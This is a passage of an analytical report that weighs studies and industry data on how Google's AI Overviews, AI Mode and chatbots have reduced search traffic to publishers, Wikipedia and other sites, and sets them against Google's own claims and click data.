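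People's behaviour suggests that they get something from AI Overviews. When one appeared, many stopped looking, presumably because it had told them what they wanted to know. Agarwal's explanation is that people use whatever is at the top of the page and are just as content with links when there is nothing above them. If so, AI Overviews are useful but hardly more useful than the pages they replace, and publishers would be losing a good deal of traffic for a small gain in convenience for searchers.

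Stephanie Wang and colleagues have since reached a similar conclusion in an experiment published in August 2026 (discussed in Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research*). Their paper's title states that AI in search reduces referrals to publishers without improving the user experience.

### The AI Mode group

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group and 0.64 in the group without AI Overviews. About 70% of the AI Mode group's searches led to no organic click. Agarwal and Sen counted a conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so clicks per question may have been even lower.

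This result is much less reliable than the main one, because many people avoided AI Mode by uninstalling the extension or installing another one that forces Google to show a plain list of links. The people who stayed presumably minded AI Mode least, and they may also have been the least inclined to click on links. If so, the low click rate overstates how much AI Mode would reduce other people's clicks.

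PPC Land reports that even those who stayed gave lower scores than the control group, by 1.14 points for satisfaction, 1.15 for quality of information and 0.87 for ease of finding it. But the extension sent them to AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach their bank's website. Someone who chooses to open AI Mode to ask a complicated question might like it better. The experiment suggests that publishers would lose more visits if Google made AI Mode the default, but it doesn't show how many more.

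### Pew's browsing study

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had studied real browsing a year earlier without assigning anyone to a group. For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 adults let an app record the address of every web page they visited in March 2025. Pew had drawn the panel from a sample of home addresses, which makes it more representative than volunteers from Prolific. The app did not record what the results pages looked like, so in April the researchers repeated the participants' 68,879 searches and found that 12,593 produced an AI Overview.

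People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the AI Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These click rates are far below those in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where half of the searches without an AI Overview led to a click. Part of the reason may be that Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page collected in April. If Google's results had changed since March, Pew would have counted a real click as leaving Google for some other site. The gap between 8% and 15% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

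Chapekis and colleagues, who carried out the study at Pew, state that they cannot make causal claims, although Fortune (2025) wrote that web creators now seemed to "have their proof". Google decides which queries to answer, and it might choose those that would have produced few clicks anyway. For example, someone who asks how old the pope is wants a number, and so has less reason to click than someone who asks how to contest a parking fine, who may want a whole page of advice. If Google answers the first kind of question more often, search pages with AI Overviews will get fewer clicks even if the AI Overviews have no effect.

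Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors. The regression accounted for each query's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. The odds of a click were still about half as high when an AI Overview appeared, though the gap was narrower for longer queries. But the questions about the pope and the parking fine both begin with "how" and are about the same length, so these controls don't adjust for the difference between them. PPC Land quotes Google as saying the study relied on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

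The experiment also provides a check on how much this problem matters. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, searches with an AI Overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 40%. An observational study that treated this gap as the effect of AI Overviews would have been nearly right, since the true effect was 38%. Without AI Overviews, the searches Google chose to answer would have received almost as many clicks as the others. This makes Pew's result more credible but doesn't prove it right, because Google answered only 18% of searches in Pew's data and may have been picking easier questions at the time.

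### The click-through studies by Ahrefs and Seer

Marketing firms have studied many more searches than academics, using click records from Google Search Console. They also have a commercial interest in the results. Ahrefs sells software that helps websites rank well in search, and its study includes instructions for using that software to find AI Overviews. Seer Interactive is a marketing agency that advises brands on the changes it measures.

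The Ahrefs study in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) covers 150,000 keywords (search terms) that had an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational keywords that did not. For both sets, Ahrefs calculated the average desktop click-through rate of the top-ranked page in that month and in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed.

| Keywords | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
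|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview in December 2025 | 0.073 | 0.016 | −78% |
| Informational, without an AI Overview | 0.076 | 0.039 | −49% |

Click-through rates fell by about half even without AI Overviews, so Ahrefs could not attribute the whole 78% to them. It assumed instead that both sets would have fallen in the same proportion if Google had never introduced the feature. The expected rate for the first set is then

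**0.073 × (0.039 ÷ 0.076) = 0.037**

The actual rate was 0.016, which is 58% lower when calculated from the unrounded figures. Assuming instead that both sets would have fallen by the same number of percentage points gives 56%, so the choice of assumption makes little difference.

The more important question is whether the two sets of keywords would have followed the same trend without AI Overviews. Their click-through rates were almost the same at the start, which is reassuring. But Ahrefs sorted the keywords by what Google was showing in 2025, and Google may have added AI Overviews to queries that were losing clicks for other reasons, such as the spread of other features that answer people on the results page. Law says at one point that AI Overviews correlate with lower click-through rates and at another that they reduce them. Ahrefs went further in a press release headlined "Now Cost Websites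 58 of Their Clicks" (meaning 58%), referring to AI Overviews. Even if the relationship is causal, the 58% applies only to the top-ranked page on searches with an AI Overview. Law's estimate for the tenth result is 19%.

Ahrefs' 58% is therefore best compared with the loss of about 48% that Agarwal and Sen measured for the first result below an AI Overview at the top of the page. The two figures are reasonably close, given the different methods, but the studies differ on lower results. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the second and third results lost at least as large a share of their clicks as the first, while in Ahrefs' data the losses shrink steadily down the page.

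Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) follows the same queries month by month and covers 53 brands, 5.47 million queries and 2.43 billion organic impressions.

| Organic click-through rate | January 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an AI Overview | 3.19% | 1.31% | 2.33% | 2.36% |
| Queries without one | 2.75% | 3.16% | 3.88% | 3.82% |

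The click-through rate for queries with an AI Overview fell by more than half during 2025, then recovered a little over half of the loss in two months. Seer had predicted a further decline. The exact rates show an 80% increase during the recovery, while Seer reports 85%, based on rounded figures.

Click-through rates also rose on queries without an AI Overview, by 21% from December to February, so part of the recovery must have another cause, perhaps the time of year. The recovery is therefore not evidence that people are getting used to AI Overviews and clicking again. Seer did not adjust for seasons and warns against forecasting growth from two months of data.

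Seer also labeled queries by whether they had an AI Overview at the end of the period, and applied that label to every earlier month. Some of the queries in the first row may have had no AI Overview in January 2025, which could be why people clicked on them more often than on the others. In an earlier Seer Interactive study with different data, however, queries that later got AI Overviews had lower click-through rates from the start.

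Part of the decline in click-through rate in 2025 occurred because brands appeared in more places, not because they lost visits. Between September and October, impressions on informational queries where an AI Overview cited the brand rose from 15.8 million to 33.1 million, while clicks stayed at about 400,000, so the click-through rate fell by half. In November, clicks fell by a quarter.

Seer also reports that a brand gets 120% more organic clicks per impression when the AI Overview cites it than when it does not, and advises marketers to treat winning citations as a core service. It acknowledges that the relationship is only a correlation, because well-known sites are more likely both to be cited and to attract clicks. The figure also depends heavily on one client, which accounts for 47% of the impressions without a citation and has an unusually low click-through rate of 0.20%. Without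 that client, the advantage drops from 120% to about 29%.

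## What has happened to traffic across websites

A fall in clicks on one kind of results page does not show how many readers a website has lost, because many other things affect its traffic. Wikipedia is the best site for estimating what traffic would have been without AI answers, because it publishes detailed traffic records and covers the same subjects in many languages.

### The Wikipedia study

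Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared changes in search visits to English Wikipedia articles with changes for German and French articles on the same subjects, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until March 2025, so during 2024 many readers of the English edition saw them while most readers of the other two did not. If search visits to an English article fell while visits to its German counterpart held steady, AI Overviews would be an obvious possible cause.

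The October 2026 version of the study uses monthly counts of visits that came directly from search engines. It covers 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German and 530,873 in both English and French. The counts run from December 2023 to December 2024, covering five months before the American launch and eight months from May onwards. The statistical model accounts for each article's normal level of traffic and removes proportional changes that affect both languages in the same month. The estimated effect is any change that remains in English traffic from May onwards.

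Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German articles and 4.82% relative to the French articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan apply the average of the two results to about 1.85 billion search visits a month, which gives a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

These estimates assume that traffic in the different languages would have followed the same trend if Google had never launched AI Overviews. The trends did not differ significantly before May 2024, and a test using March as a false launch date showed no effect. But traffic diverged between the languages in some individual months. The result holds only if month-to-month divergences after the launch were no more than 40% (for German) or 35% (for French) as large as the biggest one before it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan consider this reassuring, but a run of later divergences as large as the biggest earlier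 one could explain the entire fall in traffic.

The choice of comparison language matters even more. Compared with Japanese articles up to July 2024, the English ones lost 16.5%, about three times as much. Seasons may be part of the reason, because the "after" months are May, June and July, and the study has no data from the summer of 2023 to show how much English traffic normally drops when schools close. The comparisons with German and French articles are more credible because they run to December and German and French school calendars are closer to the American one.

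### Why an earlier version reported 15%

The figure usually quoted from this study, a fall of about 15%, comes from the April 2026 version. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026), for example, cites it. The April version counted all page views, not just visits from search, on 52,262 popular English articles and compared them with articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Its "after" period began on 22 March 2024, when Google started testing AI Overviews on some American searches.

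But the largest difference is that the April version compared falls in the number of views, while the October version compares percentage falls. The averages in the April version show how much this matters.

| Daily views per article | Before | After | Fall in views | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458.4 | 1,216.2 | 242 | 17% |
| Four other languages | 153.4 | 132.7 | 21 | 14% |

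Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221 views, which is 15% of the English average. But English articles had more than nine times as many views as the others, so a decline common to all languages would remove far more views from English. In proportional terms, English kept 83.4% of its views and the other languages kept 86.5%:

**0.834 ÷ 0.865 = 0.964**

By this calculation, English lost only about 3.6% relative to the other languages. The April version reported 3.5% from a proportional model, as a check on its main result. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had preferred absolute numbers because publishers earn money from each visit. That is a good reason to count lost visits, but it does not justify attributing a general decline in readership to AI Overviews. The 5% in the October version is the better estimate.

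### The effect on readers who had AI Overviews

The 5% is an average over all readers of English Wikipedia, and only about 40% of its traffic comes from the United States. If readers elsewhere were unaffected, the whole loss must have come from the American 40%:

**5.14% ÷ 0.40 = 12.9%**

Using the German and French results separately gives 13.6% and 12.0%.

This rough correction assumes that nobody outside the United States saw AI Overviews, but Google extended them to Britain, India and four other countries on 15 August 2024, and to more than 100 countries and territories by the end of October. If 60% of readers had access on average over the eight months, the same calculation gives 8.6%. The correction also assumes that Americans account for the same share of search visits as of all visits, and that English-language readers elsewhere would otherwise have behaved like German and French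 ones. On these estimates, Wikipedia probably lost around a tenth of its search visits from people who had AI Overviews in 2024.

### What publishers' records show

Most other evidence comes from publishers' trade bodies and companies that measure traffic for publishers. Their data show how visits changed, but can't isolate the effect of AI answers because there is no comparison group.

The largest series comes from Chartbeat, which sells traffic-measurement software. Its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* draws on more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), page views from Google Search fell by 34% from December 2024 to December 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, reports a steeper fall of 40% from July 2025 to July 2026 across hundreds of publishers,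 twice the previous year's rate. Falls of 20% and then 40% would leave 48% of the original traffic, so these publishers have lost about half their visits from Google Search in two years.

Such figures depend on the starting month. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports Chartbeat data for more than 2,500 sites, prepared for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Google Search referrals fell by a third in the year to November 2025 but were only 21% lower than in May 2023. They must therefore have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of an American presidential election. Part of the 2025 fall was a return from that peak, but the election cannot explain all of it, because the fall from December to December was just as large.

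More recent data from North America show that search's share of publishers' page views fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). Southern (2026) cautions in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share does not by itself mean fewer page views from search, since other sources may have grown. But Rijo reports that overall traffic held up. If the total stayed the same, page views from search fell by 43%, close to Abu-Fadel's figure.

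Publishers' total traffic has fallen much less than their search traffic. Axios reports that average weekly page views dropped by 6% between 2024 and 2025, and attributes this to ordinary causes such as the lack of a major election. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* describes traffic as "redistributing", with other sources replacing what was lost from search. One of these sources is internal traffic, which comes from readers clicking from one page of a site to another. Chartbeat reports that it grew from about 38% of page views at news and media sites in 2024 to about 41% from November 2025.

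That increase may not mean that internal page views grew. Suppose that of every 100 page views, 20 come from search and 38 are internal. If search page views fall by a third, about 93 page views remain, and the same 38 internal ones make up 41% of them. Dark social, Chartbeat's term for visits with no recorded source, such as those from emails and messaging apps, rose from 7% to 10%. The fall in search traffic alone can't explain a rise that large, so some readers seem to have found other routes.

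The biggest American news sites have fared worse. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites Similarweb estimates that their total visits fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This comparison also starts in the election month and includes visits of every kind.

Trade bodies have reported smaller falls over shorter periods. Digital Content Next, which represents American publishers, found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in its members' referrals from Google Search over eight weeks in 2025. In Britain, the Association of Online Publishers commissioned a study of eight large publishing groups with 147 web domains and 10.8 billion page views. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026), by the head of the association, reports that the groups' visits from Google Search fell by 7.1%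 between the first and second quarters of 2025. Both organisations campaign for publishers, and neither sample includes many small sites.

The headline of Reeves's article is a forecast based on that one quarterly change. If traffic lost 7.1% every quarter, 52% of it would remain after nine quarters, in the third quarter of 2027. But the study covers only six months and has no figures from the same months of 2024, so it cannot separate a trend from seasonal change. Visits to sports pages rose by 37% and visits to travel pages by 22%, which suggests that the season mattered a good deal. Another widely quoted figure, a 43% fall over three years, is also a forecast, from a Reuters Institute survey of 280 media leaders (University of Oxford, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*).

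### Other causes of the decline

Some of the losses began before AI Overviews existed. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews were available for only the last third of that period. Wikipedia's audience was also already shrinking. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* cites an estimate that the number of Wikipedia users fell by 16.5% between March 2022 and March 2025.

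Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that direct visits to news sites, from people who type in an address or use a bookmark, declined moderately before May 2024. Visits from search held steady until then, after which both fell. The later fall in search visits fits the arrival of AI Overviews, but AI answers on Google don't explain well why fewer people typed in a newspaper's address. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that readers had been losing the habit of visiting news sites for some time and that AI is not the root cause. However, Chartbeat's data show direct visits growing in the most recent period, so the loss of habitual readers may not be a general trend.

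Google also released a core update, a broad revision of how it ranks results, in August 2024, three months after AI Overviews launched in the United States. Either change could explain why a site lost visits that autumn. The two effects are easier to separate in the Wikipedia study than in publishers' records, because a worldwide ranking change would affect German and French articles as well as English ones.

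Google Discover also complicates the figures. Discover is a feed of recommended articles that people see on their phones without searching. By the last quarter of 2025 it supplied 67.5% of Google's traffic to news organisations, while the share from web search had dropped from 51% in 2023 to 27%, according to PPC Land. Counting both as "search" can hide a fall in web search traffic. In an earlier Chartbeat series of 565 British and American news sites, covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, search including Discover provided 19% of traffic in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. Traffic from Discover has since declined too, by 15% from December 2024 to December 2025 according to Axios, and Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that the decline later steepened. AI Overviews cannot have directly caused those losses, because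 people don't enter queries in Discover.

Some people have replaced Google searches with questions to a chatbot. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 Americans who began using ChatGPT or a similar service in its first year. Their searching did not change for about five months, then declined until it was 21.7% lower relative to people who had not yet started. Searches phrased as questions fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. The data end in 2023, so AI Overviews could not have caused the decline. If a third of all searchers reduced their searching by the same percentage, total searches would fall by about 7%. Programmers turned to chatbots especially quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, dropped by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release.

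The estimate from Agarwal and Sen's experiment excludes the effect of chatbots, because people in both groups could use them. Publishers' traffic records include that effect, so they overstate how much AI answers on Google have changed traffic.

Bots that pass for human readers can also distort traffic counts. In mid-2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, saw an apparent surge in readers from Brazil that turned out to be mostly bots. After tightening its filters, the foundation found that human traffic was down 8% from a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *From clicks to chat*.

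### How many visitors chatbots send back

Chatbots replace only a small part of the traffic that publishers have lost. Page views from ChatGPT links more than tripled from December 2024 to December 2025, but Axios reports that all chatbots together accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views. In North America alone, search's share of page views fell nine percentage points in a year.

The true number is probably higher, because visits from chatbot apps often have no Referer header, and Chartbeat would count those as dark social. But even if chatbots caused the entire rise in dark social up to January 2026, they would have added only three percentage points.

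News and media sites receive the most page views from chatbots in total but the fewest per article. Sites with practical advice, such as those on health and gardening, tend to get more per article. A person may still open a page on lawn care after a chatbot has summarised it, perhaps to follow the steps. Chatbots send so few visits overall that this does little to replace visits from search.

### Which sites lose and which gain

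Pages that explain how to do something lost the most Google traffic in the British study. Google referrals to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20% in one quarter, and those to how-to articles about food and drink fell by 54%. Referrals to opinion articles rose by 4%, and those to product reviews fell by only 1%. The season may have affected some of these figures, particularly for food, but the pattern fits what AI Overviews can replace, because a recipe or a set of steps loses less when summarised than a columnist's argument does.

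Breaking news is less exposed to AI answers, since Google shows few of them on fast-changing subjects. In the British study, news publishers lost about 5% of their Google referrals, compared with 18% for consumer and business titles. But Chartbeat's sample, which includes many news publishers, shows large losses of search traffic. This is one reason to doubt that AI Overviews alone explain the decline.

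Small sites have done much worse than large ones. Chartbeat's two-year figures, published by Axios in March 2026, are as follows.

| Average daily page views | Change in visits from search engines |
|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | −60% |
| 10,000–100,000 | −47% |
| More than 100,000 | −22% |

Readers search for a well-known newspaper by name, and these searches rarely produce an AI answer, while a small gardening site depends on general questions because fewer people know its name. It is unclear from the published figures when Chartbeat measured each site's size. If it did so at the end of the two years, some sites would be in the smallest group because they had lost so many visitors, and the gap would look wider than it is. But Padilla and colleagues found a similar pattern with another method. After people started using chatbots, their traffic to the 500 largest websites did not fall significantly,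 but their traffic to the mostly small sites that make up the bottom quarter of web traffic fell by 41.8%.

There is little evidence about online shops. Google has rarely shown AI Overviews to people who are ready to buy, which should protect shops better than sites that review or explain products. That protection may be weakening. UCLA Anderson Review cites data from the marketing software company Semrush showing that 91.3% of searches with an AI Overview were informational in January 2025, but only 57.1% were by October.

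Reddit appears to have gained from AI Overviews. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary search results but keeps them out of AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues used this rule to compare 70,683 non-adult communities with 34,329 adult ones before and after 15 August 2024, when AI Overviews reached six more countries. Relative to the adult communities, the non-adult ones had a 12.0% rise in daily comments and a 12.4% rise in the number of people commenting.

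The actual growth was smaller than 12%. The average ordinary community rose from 105.4 comments a day to 114.5, while the average adult community fell from 32.3 to 28.8. More than a quarter of the estimated gain therefore comes from the decline of the adult communities. Any other change that favoured ordinary communities over adult ones, such as a ranking update, would also look like an effect of AI Overviews. The study also counts comments, which may not rise and fall with visits.

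The results still help explain why Wikipedia and Reddit fared differently. Zhang and colleagues distinguish facts, such as the capital of France, from experiences, such as what it is like to live in Paris. An AI answer can replace a page that states a fact, but a summary of people's experiences may make someone want to read or join the discussion. Communities based on experience gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 for those based on facts. Small and medium-sized communities gained proportionally more than the largest ones, perhaps because AI Overviews showed them to people who would otherwise not have found them.

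The gain may not last, because AI Mode lets readers ask Google follow-up questions they might otherwise have asked on Reddit. After AI Mode launched worldwide in August 2025, experience-based communities lost their entire advantage in comments, and their advantage in the number of commenters shrank by 59%.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the decline range from 5% to 40%, largely because they measure different things.

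| Source | What it measures | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Search visits to English Wikipedia, relative to German and French | May–December 2024 | −5% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Organic clicks with AI Overviews shown instead of hidden | Early 2026 | −15% to −19% |
| Association of Online Publishers | Google Search visits to eight British groups | First to second quarter of 2025 | −7% |
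| Digital Content Next | Google Search visits to the median member | Eight weeks in 2025, year on year | −10% |
| Chartbeat | Page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% |
| Chartbeat | Visits from Google Search | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |

The Wikipedia study and the experiment were both designed to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, and their results are compatible. In 2024, many of the Wikipedia readers had no AI Overviews, and Google showed the overviews on fewer searches than it did later. Correcting for the readers without them brings the Wikipedia estimate to around a tenth, and the growth of AI Overviews by 2026 could plausibly explain the rest of the gap between the two results.

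Chartbeat's figures include every cause of decline. If AI Overviews removed 17% of publishers' search visits, and 48% of those visits remained after two years, the part left to explain is

**0.48 ÷ 0.83 = 0.58**

Other causes would then have reduced search visits by 42%, even if AI Overviews had their full effect within those two years. AI Mode probably contributed little, because it still handles a small share of searches. Chatbots, ranking changes and new features on Google's results pages probably account for more, but no study has measured how much each contributed.

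The 17% may be wrong for a particular publisher. Going by the experiment, a site whose visitors all came from searches with an AI Overview at the top of the page could lose 47% of them, so AI Overviews could explain almost all of a 50% loss. A newspaper that gets most of its search visits from breaking news would lose far less than 17% to AI Overviews, so most of a loss of that size would have some other cause.

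## Google's account of its traffic and the click data it has released

Google denies that it sends far fewer visitors to websites than it used to. It is in the best position to know, because it records clicks on every results page, while Chartbeat has data only from the few thousand sites that use its software. Yet Google has published few figures to support its account. In December 2026 it began giving site owners click data for AI answers, but those data cannot show how many visits sites have lost because of the answers.

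### Google's claims about total clicks

Google gave its fullest account in August 2025, when Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Search had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid explained that AI Overviews lead people to search more and ask longer, more complex questions, and that they put more links on the page, which gives websites more chances to get clicks. Reid also said that reports of dramatic losses often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that happened before Google introduced its AI features. Nick Fox, another Google executive, had made the same point about timing on a podcast that May, according to PPC Land. The timing objection is fair for some of the evidence, such as Business Insider's losses, which began two years before AI Overviews.

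However, Reid gave no figures for clicks or searches and did not say how large a fall would still count as "relatively stable". A commentator in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that if people search more and total clicks stay the same, the average search must produce fewer clicks. Google's account is consistent with its critics' on that point, but they disagree about whether extra searches make up for the drop in clicks per search.

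Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put a number on the extra searches in July 2025. Pichai told investors that AI Overviews were driving "over 10% more queries" of the types that show them, as quoted in *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025). An increase of 10% would not make up for the loss of clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured. If all of those queries showed an AI Overview and got 38% fewer clicks as a result, the clicks that remained would be

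**1.10 × 0.62 = 0.68**

of the original number, a loss of 32%. Searches of these types would have to increase by about 61% to bring clicks back to the old level. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched, although their margin of error leaves room for a rise of 10%.

Reid's claim about total clicks was still plausible at the time. In March 2025, AI Overviews appeared on 18% of searches by Pew's American panel. If they cut clicks on those searches by 38% and other searches stayed the same, total clicks would have fallen by about 7%:

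**0.18 × 0.38 = 0.07**

A 7% rise in searches, whatever the cause, would have kept total clicks about level. The claim that clicks held level would be harder to defend for 2026. With AI Overviews on 42% of searches, clicks would fall by 16%, and people would need to search 19% more to offset the drop.

Google's later statements don't allow a comparison over time. In July 2026, Fox wrote that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week" and that Search as a whole still sent billions a day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) notes that Fox did not say whether either number was higher than before. The weekly figure is also modest relative to the more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews, since two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user.

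### How publishers can lose visits while the total holds steady

Reid accepted that some sites were losing traffic and attributed this to changes in what people want. She said that people increasingly click on forums, videos, podcasts and posts with first-hand accounts, and that sites with in-depth reviews or original analysis were generally gaining traffic. Some independent evidence fits this, including the growth of Reddit and the British study in which opinion articles gained Google traffic while how-to guides lost it.

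Suppose, using invented numbers, that Google sends out 100 million clicks a month. A large forum gets 10 million, and 900 smaller sites get 100,000 each. A year later, the forum gets 28 million and the others get 80,000 each. The total is still 100 million, but the smaller sites have each lost a fifth of their clicks. Google could report that clicks were stable while a trade body that surveyed the smaller sites reported a 20% fall, and both would be correct.

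PPC Land reports that Fox cited the growth of web content as evidence that "the web is thriving". That growth shows that people are still publishing, but if total clicks stay steady, it also means fewer clicks per page on average.

Reid did not say whether clicks to "websites" include those to YouTube, which Google owns. If they do, total clicks could hold steady while Google moved visits from other companies' sites to its own. The distinction could matter a good deal because Reid named videos among the things people increasingly choose.

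Different baselines also explain some of the disagreement. Reid compared the summer of 2025 with the summer of 2024, when Americans already had AI Overviews, so the comparison doesn't show any clicks lost at the launch. Chartbeat's 34% fall runs from December 2024 to December 2025, and its 40% fall begins in July 2025, only weeks before Reid wrote. Most of the losses Chartbeat recorded may therefore have come too late to appear in Reid's figures.

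### Whether the remaining clicks are better

Reid also wrote that average click quality had increased and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year earlier. Reid defined a quality click as one where the user doesn't quickly click back, but did not say how quickly, or what share of clicks met the definition.

Google reasons that an AI answer covers the basics, so the people who still click are those who want more. Publishers would then mostly lose visitors who would have left within seconds anyway. Suppose a site gets 100 clicks, and 40 of those visitors go straight back to Google. If an AI answer removes 38 of the 40, the site loses more than a third of its visits but keeps all 60 visitors who would have stayed. Quality clicks, meaning those from visitors who stay, rise from 60% of its clicks to 97%.

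Agarwal and Sen's experiment tests this idea, because their extension also recorded what people did after a click. Search Engine Journal reports that clicks made with and without AI Overviews showed no measurable difference in time on site, returns to search or bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave almost at once). The experiment recorded thousands of clicks, so it should have detected a change as large as the one in the example above, where the share of visitors who go straight back falls from 40% to 3%. If that share stays the same, quality clicks fall by 38%, just as total clicks do. AI Overviews might still improve the quality of clicks slightly, but not by enough to make up for the lost visits.

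The experiment contradicts Reid's explanation that AI answers raise quality, but Google could still be right that average quality rose over the year. The experiment did not compare one year with another, and Google may, for example, have improved its ranking in that time.

Google's definition of a quality click is also just a rough guide to what a visit is worth. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) argues that clicks and time spent are imperfect signs of success, because people can click and be disappointed or get what they need without clicking. Under Google's definition, someone who finds the date of the next full moon on an astronomy site and goes back after five seconds has not made a quality click, but someone who spends three minutes failing to find the right mowing height in a long article has. The paper's argument also partly supports Google, since a search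 without a click may have served the user well, though the publisher earns nothing from that search.

### The release of click data

Before June 2026, Search Console combined data from AI features and ordinary results, so site owners could not check Google's claims against their own traffic. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate reports on 3 June. These showed how often AI features displayed a site's links, broken down by page, country, device and date, but not how often people clicked them. Only some sites had access at first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026) found in August that many more sites had the reports, which still did not include clicks or queries.

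A publisher can learn little about its readers from an impression count alone, since the count could double without anyone clicking. The count can also understate the number of links, because two links to the same site in one answer add only one impression to the site's total, according to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*.

*Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google had until 3 December to give British publishers click data, and that some of them were waiting for it before they tried opting out of AI answers. A month before the deadline, Google still had nothing to announce, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). Google released the data on 1 December and announced the change in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew,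 2026), a post by one of its employees. The deadline probably explains the timing, although Google gave the data to sites worldwide.

The reports still don't list the searches people made. Schwartz (2026) explains in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google sorts searches into topics, called query groups, because many searches are unique and publishing them could compromise privacy. A gardening site can therefore learn that AI answers cite it for lawn care, but not which questions led people to click.

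### The first readings

Along with the data, Google published one statistic about the web as a whole. Schwartz quotes it as saying that, among sites that appear in its AI features every day, "50% see a higher click-through rate" in those features than in Search overall. The other half must see the same rate or a lower one. Google did not say how large the differences were, and the statistic counts every site equally, whether it is a hobbyist's blog or Wikipedia. If the largest sites were mostly in the lower half, the click-through rate for all AI features together could be far below that of ordinary search.

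Early checks by outsiders show how that could happen. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that ten sites had a combined click-through rate in AI features less than half their rate in web search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, examined about ten sites, which may overlap with Southern's. Schwartz's sites had 165 million impressions in AI features and about 250,000 clicks, a combined rate of 0.15%.

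One site accounted for 92.8% of those impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so its click-through rate was about 0.11%. The other sites had a combined rate of about 0.66%, and rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Schwartz's site had a rate of 0.7% in AI features, compared with 0.4% in Search overall. When Schwartz polled other people who work on search, slightly fewer reported a higher rate in AI features than reported a lower one. The respondents were self-selected, but the result is close to Google's 50%.

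Results also differ between types of site. Wilson-Beales (2026), whose newsletter advises publishers, found in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that a site's links usually drew fewer clicks per impression in AI features than they did overall. AI features supplied a noticeable minority of search clicks on the typical site. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while the click-through rate fell on most. By contrast, *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that AI features had a higher click-through rate than regular search for most of a marketing agency's small-business clients. Both authors used sites they already had access to, and Wilson-Beales says that the sample is not fair and that Google's statistic may be correct.

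A few days after the release, Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* that AI features had a lower click-through rate than regular results across whole sites, but a higher rate on the same pages for every page type except home pages. An invented example shows how both findings can be true.

| | Ordinary results | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | 400 clicks from 1,000 impressions (40%) | 10 clicks from 100 impressions (10%) |
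| Articles | 180 clicks from 9,000 impressions (2%) | 297 clicks from 9,900 impressions (3%) |
| Whole site | 580 clicks from 10,000 impressions (5.8%) | 307 clicks from 10,000 impressions (3.1%) |

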